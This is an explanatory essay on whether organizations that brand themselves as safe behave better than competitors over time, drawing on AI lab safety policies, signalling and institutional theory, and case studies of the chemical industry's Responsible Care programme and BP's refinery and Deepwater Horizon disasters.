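# Do organizations that brand themselves as safe behave differently from their competitors over time?

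## What counts as a safety-branded organization, and how a difference could be shown

Safety branding means presenting safety or ethics to customers, staff, investors or governments as central to an organization's identity. Chemical manufacturers, an oil company, banks and medical companies have done it, and more recently so have several of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. An engineer may choose an employer because of such branding, a saver may choose a bank, and a government may regulate an industry more lightly if officials believe that the companies already police themselves. Evidence can help answer the separate question of whether the branding also predicts what an organization later does.

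### Who counts

Almost every company says that it takes safety seriously, so a company counts as safety-branded only if the claim is central to how it presents itself. This means that it gave safety or ethics as a main reason for its existence, or as a main reason to deal with it rather than with a competitor, and did so before the conduct being judged. The timing matters because companies could otherwise be chosen for the sample based on how they turned out. If a chemical company adopts a safety slogan after an explosion, its record counts only from the slogan onwards. If it drops the slogan after a second explosion, it stays in the sample, because removing it would also remove the failure from the count.

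The comparison group consists of competitors in the same business and period that did not make safety central to their identity. This group is hard to identify in AI. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), a proposal for joint safety research, quotes OpenAI's and Anthropic's statements of purpose and notes that other leading companies have made similar ones. It adds that all of them are private companies with an incentive to win market share. A statement of purpose is therefore not enough to show that a company is safety-branded. It helps to ask what the company told people who had alternatives, such as recruits, investors and regulators, and whether it wrote safety into its founding documents or legal structure.

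A frontier lab is a company that trains some of the world's most capable AI models. California law sets numerical thresholds for a similar category. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and a "large" frontier developer as one with annual revenues above $500 million.

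A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests its models for, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and what it will do if a model has them. Twelve companies had one when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). They include Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA, which made their names with other products, so having a framework doesn't prove that a company brands itself as safe. California law also now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, comply with it, and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change, according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

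A pause commitment goes further by promising to stop training or releasing models if safeguards are inadequate. METR found conditions for halting release in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in eight. Amazon and xAI had conditions only for release, while Magic and NVIDIA had them only for development. Such commitments can also contain exceptions. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's commitment had a footnote that would have let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent safeguards.

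A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, which governs many of them, directors must also weigh the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. In practice this duty is closer to a permission than a constraint, because the intended beneficiaries cannot enforce it. Only shareholders can, and only if together they hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. The board must report to shareholders on the public benefit at least every two years, but it picks the standards for the report and need not publish it unless the company's charter or bylaws require it.

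A Delaware ruling in July 2026 shows how much discretion directors of public benefit corporations have. The directors of one such company, MPower Financing, which was short of cash, had approved a rescue that let two lenders raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Shareholders sued, arguing that the directors owed them the best price. According to *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026), the court held that directors of such companies have no duty to pursue the highest price to the exclusion of everything else. It dismissed the case because the statute protects decisions by informed directors with no personal stake. Nobody in the case challenged how the board had weighed the public benefit. The same protection would presumably cover a board that gave up revenue for safety and one that, after due deliberation, gave up safety for revenue.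 So although adopting this legal form is decent evidence that a company wanted the brand, it is weak evidence of what the company will do.

### Better, and for how long

People who argue about safety-branded organizations often confuse whether an organization behaves better than its competitors with whether it behaves as well as it used to. A company can decline badly and still be the best in its industry, in which case its critics and defenders can both be right while believing that they disagree.

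In a hypothetical example, a fair judge scores conduct from 0 to 10 at the start and end of a decade.

| Invented scores | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branded firm | 8 | 6 | −2 |
| Competitors (average) | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| Branded firm's lead | 3 | 2 | −1 |

Drift is a lasting move away from an organization's own earlier commitments, and the branded firm has drifted by 2. But its competitors fell too, perhaps because the whole market became more hurried. Relative drift subtracts their change from the firm's, which gives 2 − 1 = 1. The firm has lost one point more than its competitors, but it still leads them by two. If the competitors had fallen from 5 to 2 instead, relative drift would have been 2 − 3 = −1. The firm would still have got worse in absolute terms, but its lead would have grown from 3 to 4.

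The subtraction assumes that, without the brand, the firm would have changed as its competitors did. It also assumes that the firms do not influence each other, which is plainly false in AI. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and eleven other companies followed with similar ones, by Williams and Freund's count. If a branded firm leads its competitors to improve, its lead over them shrinks, and a naive reader of the table would mistake its success for failure. A branded firm can also influence its competitors for the worse. Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's later loosening as an excuse for their own.

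Drift can also occur in a company's wording, structure or conduct. Drift in wording is a change in its published promises. Drift in structure is a change in who holds power, for example when a company dissolves an ethics board or alters its legal form. Drift in conduct is a change in what the company actually tests, releases, spends or refuses. One kind can occur without the others. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its pause commitment but left all its existing safeguards in place, so that change, taken alone, was drift in wording but not in conduct. A company can also stop following its policy without changing the text. Wording is the easiest of the three to track, since anyone can compare two versions of a document, so it tends to get more attention than it deserves.

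The most informative evidence is a choice made for safety that loses the organization money, time, customers or political favour. When the safe course is also the profitable one, careful and careless companies will both take it, so the choice doesn't distinguish them. Conflicts between safety and self-interest are rare. Companies also have reasons to exaggerate what they gave up, so both the sacrifice and its size need checking.

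### Five accounts of what a brand does

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) works out when a claim about oneself carries information. In its model, an employer cannot see how productive applicants are. Weaker applicants are worth 1 to the employer and stronger ones are worth 2. Education does not affect productivity, but *y* units of it cost a weaker applicant *y* and a stronger one only *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** units and 1 to everyone else. Weaker applicants then do best to skip education if 1 > 2 − *y\**, which means *y\** > 1. Stronger applicants do best to get *y\** units if 2 − *y\**/2 > 1, which means *y\** < 2. Any *y\** between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly. If *y\** is below 1, everyone gets the education and the employer learns nothing from it.

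A signal, however costly, distinguishes two groups only if it costs one more than the other. *Signaling Theory*, a review of management research by Connelly, Certo and colleagues, states more generally that the best signals are very costly for low-quality senders and less so for high-quality ones. Almost any company can issue a mission statement, so it does little to distinguish them. A promise that hurts only a company with no intention of keeping it is much closer to Spence's useful range.

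Spence confined the model to people who enter the market too seldom to build a reputation. A company that goes back to the same investors, recruits and regulators every year can build one, and losing it can itself be the cost. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls this "tying hands" and distinguishes it from three other kinds of cost in AI. Sunk costs, such as large testing facilities, are paid at the outset. Installment costs, such as continuing verification, fall due later. Reducible costs, such as investment in models whose workings people can interpret, are paid up front but can be recovered over time. Reducible costs are the weakest evidence of the four, because a company might bear them for ordinary commercial reasons.

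If safety branding is a costly signal, branded firms should behave better than their competitors only where the claim was hard to make, and their lead should shrink as the claim gets easier to imitate. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) lists, among the problems for any signal of good intent, how hard it is to send the signal without doing the deed it stands for and how its meaning changes over time under bad incentives. Safety frameworks have changed in this way. Publishing one set a company apart in 2023, but the law now requires large developers in California to do it.

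In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argue that schools, hospitals and companies adopt the offices and procedures that society regards as proper, including safety and pollution programmes, because these bring legitimacy and resources, whether or not they help with the work. Since these procedures often get in the way of the work, organizations keep the formal policy in place while daily practice goes on without it, which is called decoupling. Their goals become vague, so that hospitals "treat, not cure, patients", and they avoid inspection because an inspector might find the gap between policy and practice. Meyer and Rowan did not regard this as fraud, and noted that people inside the organization may believe in the policy and work hard to make things come out well.

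Decoupling predicts that organizations in one industry will look alike on paper but differ in practice, and that the safety-branded ones will behave no better than any other organization with similar documents. Meyer and Rowan expected the gap between documents and practice to open where outsiders cannot easily evaluate an organization's output. Protection against rare disasters is very hard to evaluate, because most of the time a safe company and a lucky one have the same record.

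Spence's applicants differed before they went to school. More generally, a selection effect is a difference that exists because of who adopts a brand, rather than because of what the brand does to them. If careful people are more inclined to found safety-branded companies, those companies will behave better, but would have done so under any name. Selection can also run the other way, when firms with bad records adopt the brand to repair their reputations. In either case, the difference would exist before the firm adopted the brand and would not widen afterwards. A company that has had the brand since its founding has no earlier record to examine, which leaves a gap in the evidence on the AI labs in particular.

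Founders may also leave a lasting imprint. They choose the first staff, routines and stories, which may outlast both the founders' tenure and the conditions in which they made sense. Becker (2025), in *Mechanisms of Organizational Imprinting*, accepts that this influence can last a long time but adds that knowledge of how it arises is still limited. De Cuyper, Clarysse and Phillips (2020) followed a social venture whose founders left early. If founders do leave such an imprint, a lead should survive changes in management and market. If the lead weakens, it should do so as the early staff leave or newcomers outnumber them.

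The most pessimistic account is moral licensing, in which people behave worse after doing or claiming something good because that seems to permit it. Psychologists developed the idea from experiments on individuals, and it is far from clear that companies have anything like the conscience it depends on. If it does apply, a firm's conduct should worsen after it claims to be safe, and faster than its competitors' conduct, so the firm could end up behaving worse than they do. Decoupling predicts only that the firm will behave no better than its competitors.

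More than one of these accounts can hold for the same company. Careful founders might choose the brand and leave an imprint, and their successors might decouple the policy from the work. The accounts give reason to look at the firm's record before it adopted the brand, what it gave up to make the claim, how open it is to inspection, and what happened after the founders left.

### What a handful of cases can bear

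There are very few cases to study, especially in AI. If branding made no difference and each of three branded firms had an even chance of outdoing its competitors, all three would still do so one time in eight. Detailed histories cannot rule out luck, but they can partly make up for the small number of cases because they may show why a company made a decision.

Branded firms also attract closer scrutiny. Journalists like to report hypocrisy, and idealistic staff may be more likely to speak up when they feel let down. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a branded firm and a competitor each have ten lapses in a year, and that outsiders discover six of the branded firm's and three of the competitor's. The branded firm will then look twice as bad in the public record. The disclosures that the law requires of every large developer should narrow this difference, but only for the matters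 they cover.

A collection of famous cases will also make safety branding look worse than it is, because companies that called themselves safe are more likely to be written about if they had a disaster than if they had forty uneventful years. The best protection is to start with a list of every company that made the claim, such as the members of an industry safety programme, and to follow all of them along with the firms that never joined.

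## Responsible Care: a safety programme tested on thousands of chemical plants

The US chemical industry comes close to providing such a list. Since 1989 its main trade association has required every member to join a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care, while more than a thousand other chemical companies have not joined. Larger plants in both groups must report their toxic releases and serious accidents to the government, so researchers can compare the two groups plant by plant.

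### Why the industry wanted it

In December 1984 a toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The leak also damaged the reputations of other chemical companies. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of the public with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Industry polls also showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. A careful company could therefore do little on its own to protect its reputation. A vice president of Dow Chemical said the lesson of Bhopal was that "if another company had an accident, all of us would be hurt" (Barnett and King, 2008, *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*).

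Members of the association, now called the American Chemistry Council, signed up to ten principles and six codes containing over 100 management practices. The codes covered pollution, plant safety, workers' health, emergency planning, transport and customers' handling of products. They prescribed activities but did not specify results. The pollution code, for instance, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could have complied by using less office paper.

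Each company graded its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had expelled none by the time of King and Lenox's study. One of its board members described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law partly explains this leniency, because it limits the penalties competitors may agree to impose on each other.

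Outsiders who tried to check on members got little help. In 1992 a campaign group telephoned 192 member plants with nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that only 58% responded and 17% of those answered every question, which is about one in ten of the plants called. The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996, but when the campaigners repeated the survey two years later, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the information. The association did not require certification by independent auditors until 2005. Before then, membership was no harder for a careless company than for a careful one, and probably easier, since a careless company could skip the work. On Spence's account of signals, outsiders should therefore learn almost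 nothing from a company's membership.

### Members cleaned up more slowly

King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. The programme had 130 member companies in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and these members owned about a third of the plants.

To measure pollution, the researchers weighted each plant's reported releases of 246 chemicals by toxicity. They based the weights on the government's thresholds for reporting spills, which range from one pound for the most dangerous substances to 5,000 pounds for the mildest. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally release in its sector and year, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that estimate. A company's score was the average of its plants' scores, with larger plants counting for more.

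Membership of the programme was skewed towards heavier polluters. In 1990, its member companies polluted more than others of their size and sector, and they also tended to be larger, better known and concentrated in the more polluting sectors.

From 1990 to 1996 members also improved their scores more slowly than non-members. The difference was statistically significant but small, at 0.045 points a year on a scale where companies typically differed by about 0.8. It could have reflected some lasting feature of the companies that joined, such as older equipment. King and Lenox therefore ran a second version with "fixed effects", which gives each company its own baseline and so removes the influence of anything permanent about it. This version can estimate the programme's effect only from companies that joined or left during the period, and there were few of them. The estimate remained negative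 but was no longer significant. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that the programme did harm, but they remained fairly confident that it had not helped.

They found that until 1990, future members and non-members were cutting their total emissions at similar rates. Afterwards, non-members' annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points and members' by about 2. This gap remained significant with fixed effects, and because it opened only after the programme began, a permanent difference between the companies cannot easily explain it.

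Members fell behind non-members but did not become dirtier, since the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the whole period. King and Lenox themselves raise a more charitable reading, that the programme may have drawn attention to the companies outside it and pushed them to improve.

### Separating the programme from the companies that chose it

Suppose that companies join Responsible Care because their plants are unusually hard to clean up. Their pollution would stay high whatever the programme did, and researchers who simply compared members with non-members would wrongly blame the programme. Researchers can avoid this mistake by using the method of instrumental variables. They find something, called an instrument, that makes companies more likely to join but has no other connection with pollution at the plant being studied.

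*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger) illustrates the idea with Dow Chemical. If regulators or neighbours force Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow has already paid for part of what Responsible Care asks, so joining becomes cheaper. Dow joins as a whole company, so its plant in Louisiana also becomes a member's plant, although nothing has changed there. Pressure in New Jersey can therefore serve as an instrument for the Louisiana plant's membership.

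In the simplest case, the calculation divides the instrument's effect on pollution by its effect on the chance of membership. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 60% of plants with a sister plant under pressure are in the programme, compared with 40% of other plants, and that the first group pollutes 2% more. If the pressure could affect these plants' pollution only through membership, the extra 20 percentage points of membership produced that 2%, so membership itself raises a plant's pollution by 2% ÷ 0.20 = 10%. Companies' private reasons for joining should be equally common in both groups, so they don't affect the result.

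The method works only if that is the "only route". The programme would look better than it was if Dow developed cleaner technology in New Jersey and installed it in Louisiana, and worse than it was if Dow moved its dirtiest production from New Jersey to Louisiana. Statistical tests can expose some bad instruments but cannot prove that one is good. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also used membership of the trade association before Responsible Care existed as an instrument. This is more debatable because the association's members were dirtier to begin with, although it helps that they adjusted for each plant's earlier pollution.

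The 2013 version of their study covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. It found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with a statistically equivalent plant outside the programme. Plants in the sample were cutting pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to undoing roughly four years of reductions.

The size of this effect is uncertain. In an earlier working paper, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used a smaller sample, measured air pollution per employee, and estimated an average effect between a 2% reduction and a 12% increase. Members were about 20% dirtier in a simple comparison, but only 3% to 5% dirtier when they used instrumental variables, which suggests that most of the gap arose because dirtier companies were more likely to join. Neither version found that the programme reduced its members' pollution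 on average.

### Accidents look different

The same two economists found a much more favourable result for safety. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) examined 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a 69.3% reduction. It counted only accidents that killed somebody or put at least three people in hospital.

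Their instrument was the share of a company's toxic releases that were hazardous air pollutants. The law already required companies to cut these pollutants, so the programme's pollution code added less expense for companies that released a lot of them. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a set of slides on the study, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that this share should not affect accidents directly, because equipment that cleans exhaust gases does not prevent falls or explosions.

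In the raw figures, members' plants had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 for other plants. The benefit appears only after the model adjusts for members' plants having been more dangerous from the start. The American Chemistry Council, the trade association, uses a raw comparison that favours members. Its *Responsible Care Metrics Illustrate Meaningful Industry Progress* (2024) describes them as four times safer than manufacturing overall and three times safer than the chemical business as a whole. Neither set of raw figures shows the programme's effect, because members differ from other companies in size, equipment and type of work.

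There are good reasons to doubt that the reduction was as large as 69%. The result is significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than most researchers use. The estimates are also inconsistent. The model implies that, without the programme, members would have had 6.70 accidents per 100 plants a year involving chemical processes or breaches of the programme's codes, but only 4.31 accidents of all kinds, a total that should include the first group.

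The instrument is also questionable. In the 2013 study, companies with a larger share of hazardous air pollutants were more likely to join. Li, Khanna and Vidovic's 2017 appendix to *The Effects of Third Party Certification on Voluntary Self-Regulation of Accidents* reports that such companies were less likely to join in a later sample. The relationship may have changed over time, but the reversal makes the original explanation for it less convincing.

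Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also matched each member's plant with similar plants outside the programme. They estimated a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year, or a little under a third when calculated from members' actual accident rate. Matching cannot correct for unmeasured differences, but a modest early benefit seems plausible.

If weak checking was the programme's main fault, independent audits should have improved its results. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, tested this using data from 1,136 plants between 1996 and 2010. They compared the change in accident rates at members' plants after certification became compulsory in 2005 with the change at other plants, and found no significant effect.

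Serious accidents are so rare that this test could easily have missed a real improvement. Even the larger sample in the 2014 draft by Li and colleagues included only 150 accidents over 16 years. Given the draft's main estimate and margin of error, certification could have cut accidents at members' plants by about half, or increased them by even more, without producing a statistically significant result.

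### Who pays when something goes wrong

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the different results for pollution and accidents partly by who bears the harm. An explosion injures the company's own workers, damages its equipment and raises its insurance and legal costs. Toxic releases mostly harm other people, and because several of the chemicals were unregulated, reducing releases often brought the company no profit. Reducing them also tends to require new equipment, whereas managers can prevent some accidents just by paying more attention.

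Share prices support the first half of this explanation. Barnett and King studied 92 chemical accidents between 1980 and 2000 and found that the average accident, with three or four injuries, cost the company responsible about 1.4% of its market value. A worker's death cost another 2.6%.

But if preventing accidents is profitable, companies outside the programme had the same reason to prevent them. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran answer that executives overlook safety even when it is profitable, and that signing an annual report and facing other chief executives at regional meetings drew their attention to it. Any lead that members gained this way should shrink as competitors catch up. In a draft paper, Li and colleagues found no significant accident benefit from membership between 1995 and 2010, and suggested competitors catching up as one explanation. Audits would also add little if companies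 were already acting in their own interests.

Self-interest explains why members didn't cut pollution faster than other companies, but it doesn't explain why membership might have increased pollution. King and Lenox suggest that membership worked as a kind of insurance against outside pressure. Regulators and campaigners had less reason to press a company that could point to its membership, and that pressure had been a main reason for companies to cut pollution.

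Barnett and King's results show that Responsible Care reassured investors, at least, that a member's accident was not bad news about other chemical companies. After Bhopal but before the programme began, an average accident at one company cost others in the same line of business about 1.1% of their market value. Once the programme existed, this loss became negligible, with the reduction occurring for accidents at members' plants. The industry had therefore obtained much of what it wanted from the programme, regardless of the effect on its emissions.

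Moral licensing fits less well, because a company that felt entitled to behave worse should have grown careless about accidents too. Decoupling fits the vague codes and unanswered telephone questions, but it predicts no difference in pollution, and the 2013 study found an increase. The accident result may also have been a statistical fluke, in which case there is no split between accidents and pollution to explain. The pollution result is better supported, since two teams using different methods both failed to find a benefit.

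King and Lenox blame the lack of penalties and contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the US nuclear industry's own safety body. The institute twice gave its assessments of a plant to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown, and Joseph Rees, in a detailed study, credits the institute with reducing the risk of accidents. However, nuclear operators also suffer badly from their own accidents, so self-interest could explain their success as much as the threat of punishment does.

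### A badge and a founding identity

Responsible Care is a better guide to shared industry promises, such as the voluntary commitments made by AI companies, than to organizations founded for the sake of safety. Most of its members were established companies that had to adopt its codes to belong to a trade association, which gave them lobbying and other services. Jennifer Nash observes that such codes have emerged in industries that the public considers untrustworthy or inherently unsafe. The programme is therefore a test of defensive branding, and provides little evidence on whether founders who care about safety have a lasting influence on their organizations.

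Ownership differs as well. In Li and colleagues' draft, plants with listed parent companies made up 86% of observations of members' plants and 30% of observations of other plants. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, acknowledges that the owners of a tightly held private company may accept lower returns for the public's benefit. Founders who keep control could therefore choose to pay for the kind of safety that Responsible Care failed to deliver. A company with its own safety brand also has more to lose from failing to live up to it than one of 160 companies sharing a label.

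Even so, a company's founding identity doesn't change who bears the harm. The most informative part of a safety-branded company's record is therefore how it handles risks that fall mainly on outsiders, particularly after its founders have sold their shares or lost control.

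## BP: an oil company that branded itself as responsible

Unlike the chemical companies, which shared a badge, the British oil company BP built its own brand. In 1997 its chief executive, John Browne, broke with most of the industry by saying publicly that climate change called for action. In 2000 BP, which had just absorbed its American competitors Amoco and ARCO, replaced its shield logo with a green and yellow sunburst and began advertising itself with the slogan "Beyond Petroleum".

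The brand suggested that BP would move away from oil and would run its oil business responsibly in the meantime. BP also made the second claim directly, with a stated goal of "no accidents, no harm to people, and no damage to the environment".

### The Texas City explosion

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007), an independent federal agency, found that the explosion happened while workers were restarting a unit that raises the octane of petrol. They had pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours while the valve that should have drained it stayed shut. A badly calibrated gauge showed the level below nine feet and falling when it had actually reached 158 feet.

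The liquid spilled into a pipe at the top of the tower, and the rising pressure opened relief valves that led to a drum with a chimney open to the air. About 7,600 gallons shot out of the chimney in under two minutes and evaporated into a cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. Everyone who died was in or near temporary trailers, some of which were only 121 feet from the drum.

Connecting the drum to a flare, which burns off escaping vapour, would have prevented the disaster or made it much less severe. BP's engineers had proposed this in 2002, but the company chose a cheaper option. BP's chief executive had also ordered a 25% cut in fixed spending at all its refineries soon after the merger with Amoco. Texas City then reduced the control-room operators for that part of the plant from two to one, and its central training staff shrank from 28 to eight. According to the U.S. Chemical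 Safety Board's full report, executives asked for another 25% cut for 2005, and the refinery's manager won back less than half of it.

The Texas City refinery had belonged to Amoco until 1999. Amoco had also cut spending, and 23 workers had died there in the 30 years before the explosion, so BP's brand can't be blamed for the condition in which BP found the plant. But BP soon knew about that condition. In 2002 a new manager found the equipment "in complete decline", and internal studies kept reporting serious dangers until the explosion. BP had another warning in 2000, when its Grangemouth refinery in Scotland had three serious incidents. Company officials wrote afterwards that health, safety and the environment had been "unofficially sacrificed to cost reductions". BP had the money for repairs, since Texas City made a profit of more than $1 billion in 2004.

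### How good injury figures hid the danger

A company can be good at personal safety and bad at process safety. Personal safety means preventing accidents such as falls and car crashes, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety means preventing leaks, fires and explosions, which are much rarer but can kill many people at once, including people living nearby. It depends on factors such as sound pipes, working alarms and well-designed equipment.

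The usual measure of personal safety is the number of recordable injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers per year. Suppose two refineries each have 2,000 workers and 20 injuries a year, so both have a rate of 1. One has sound pipes and a 1% chance of a major explosion each year, while the other has corroded pipes and a 5% chance. Even the more dangerous refinery has a 77% chance of going five years without a major explosion. Managers would have to look at leaks, overdue inspections and unfinished repairs to tell the two apart.

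BP had such figures for Texas City, and they were getting worse. According to the Board's report, leaks and other accidental releases rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. The share of process safety tasks that the refinery completed on time fell from 95% to 79% over the same period. The refinery's process safety manager pointed out that this decline followed a 2003 decision to stop counting the measure towards bonuses.

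Yet in July 2004 the refinery reported its "best ever" injury rate to BP's head of refining. BP counted a death the same as an injury when calculating this rate, so the three deaths at the refinery that year barely affected it. Senior executives considered intervening further but decided against it because injury rates had improved. In mid-March 2005 the refinery warned in its business plan that it would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". Two days later, and six days before the explosion, its manager told supervisors that safety performance that year "may be the best ever".

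These failures don't fit Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's explanation for the chemical industry, where companies seemed to manage accidents better than pollution because accidents cost them money. BP failed to prevent the Texas City explosion even though it caused losses of more than $1.5 billion. One reason, found by consultants who surveyed the refinery shortly before the explosion, was that managers were judged immediately on their injury figures and budgets, whereas the results of neglected maintenance might appear "later, on someone else's watch". A manager who saved money on maintenance might therefore have moved on before the company had to pay for an explosion.

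### Comparing BP with other refiners

At the urging of the Chemical Safety Board, BP paid for an outside inquiry led by James Baker, a former US Secretary of State. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker panel, found serious weaknesses in process safety at all five of BP's American refineries. It concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that its processes were safe. It did not find enough information to say whether BP had ever deliberately withheld safety funding to save money. This is compatible with the Board's harsher account, because a general budget cut can leave maintenance underfunded without anyone deciding to make a plant less safe.

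BP's brand had not given its refineries a common safety culture. The panel found a good, open culture at Cherry Point in Washington State and a generally good one at Carson in California, but not at Texas City, Toledo or Whiting. Cherry Point and Carson had belonged to ARCO until 2000, while Texas City and Whiting had belonged to Amoco. The earlier owners seem to have had a lasting effect on safety culture, although five refineries are too few to prove it.

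The Baker panel noted that BP was "not alone" in relying on injury rates, but it made no findings about other companies. In May 2010, the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation, published a comparison using refinery inspection records from June 2007 to February 2010. It obtained the records from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety. OSHA calls a violation wilful if the employer intentionally disregarded workers' safety or showed "plain indifference" to it. If a wilful violation is also "egregious", OSHA can fine the employer separately for each instance.

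BP received 829 wilful citations, 760 of them egregious. All other refiners combined received 22.

| Refiner | All citations | Wilful, both kinds | Wilful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP | 862 | 829 | 96% |
| Sunoco | 127 | 8 | 6% |
| ConocoPhillips | 119 | 4 | 3% |
| Citgo | 101 | 2 | 2% |

These records do not establish that BP's refineries were dozens of times more dangerous than everyone else's. Inspectors may have looked harder at BP because of the 2005 explosion, and the records combine findings from a nationwide inspection programme with those from a separate investigation at Texas City. Counting every instance of a violation separately also inflates the total, and BP was contesting the fines.

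Extra inspections alone should have produced more citations of every kind, but nearly all of BP's were wilful. OSHA officials said the citations were wilful because BP had failed to fix the kinds of problems that led to the explosion, even after the agency pointed them out. The citations are therefore better evidence of how BP responded to warnings than of how dangerous its plants were. Other refiners had not received the same warnings, so nobody knows how they would have responded.

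The objection is also weaker for BP's refinery in Toledo, Ohio, which had not exploded. OSHA proposed a $3 million fine there, when the maximum for an ordinary wilful violation was $70,000. That suggests at least 40 or so wilful citations at Toledo alone, about twice the total for all of BP's competitors. OSHA said that BP had corrected problems in one part of the refinery but left them uncorrected in another.

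However, a refinery with few citations was not necessarily safe. In 2008 state inspectors cited Tesoro's refinery in Anacortes, Washington, for 17 serious violations, but after negotiations they dropped 14 of them and reduced the fine from $85,700 to $12,250. On 2 April 2010 a fire at the refinery killed seven workers.

### Deepwater Horizon and the ExxonMobil comparison

Later that month BP lost control of an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico. The blowout killed 11 workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Nearly five million barrels of oil escaped before the well was capped in July, according to a case study by MIT Sloan (2024). MIT Sloan also wrote that many analysts were surprised because BP "publicly prided itself on its commitment to safety".

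The Chemical Safety Board found much the same mistake as at Texas City. According to the Los Angeles Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012), BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, had concentrated on preventing injuries to workers rather than blowouts, and had largely ignored the lessons of two recent near-misses. The National Academies' *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) says that large accidents mostly have different causes from those that occupational safety programmes target. The Baker panel had explained this to BP three years before the blowout, although its report was about refineries, a different part of the business from drilling.

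William Reilly, who co-chaired the presidential commission on the spill, blamed a "system-wide" problem of industry complacency, not just blunders by BP, because Transocean and the contractor Halliburton had also failed and both worked for oil companies almost everywhere (quoted in the University of Alaska Anchorage's *Oil Spill Commission cites avoidable 'management failure' as Macondo blowout cause*, 2011). This is good evidence that BP's competitors were exposed to similar risks, but weaker evidence that they would have managed those contractors the same way.

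ExxonMobil is the most useful comparison because it also had a disaster but responded differently. In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and caused what was then the largest oil spill in US waters. Exxon did not brand itself as responsible, but in the early 1990s it introduced a single management system for all its operations, with common rules for assessing risks, maintaining equipment, supervising contractors and investigating accidents. The Baker panel found that BP, by contrast, gave refinery managers wide discretion without making clear what it expected of them on process safety.

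ExxonMobil also gave up money for safety. In 2006 it abandoned Blackbeard, a very deep well in the Gulf of Mexico, after spending well over $100 million, because its drilling staff thought continuing was too dangerous. Another company later drilled the well deeper without a blowout, so the caution may have been unnecessary. In the refinery records, companies other than BP received 22 wilful citations. Sunoco, ConocoPhillips and Citgo received 14 of these, so ExxonMobil received at most eight.

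ExxonMobil's system did not prevent every accident. In 2015 an explosion at its refinery in Torrance, California, threw debris close to a tank of highly toxic hydrofluoric acid. A comparison of two companies also can't show that BP's branding made it careless. Their safety records more likely differed because of how they managed their plants and how much time each had to learn from its disaster. Still, anyone who relied on the two companies' advertising to guess which was better at preventing disasters would probably have guessed wrong.

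### Climate promises and investment

On climate, BP looks better than ExxonMobil. *The clean energy claims of BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil and Shell* (Li, Trencher and Asuka, 2022) compared the four companies' words, plans and spending from 2009 to 2020. It counted how often 39 terms, such as "renewable" and "net zero", appeared in their annual reports. It also scored each company every year on a list of pledges and actions, adding a point for a step towards clean energy and subtracting one for a step away.

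BP used climate-change terms 22 times in 2009 and 326 times in 2020, although its green vocabulary shrank in the years after Deepwater Horizon. Chevron used the word "climate" only 45 times over the whole period. BP also scored highest on pledges by a wide margin. It scored much lower on actions than on pledges, but the American companies never scored above zero on actions.

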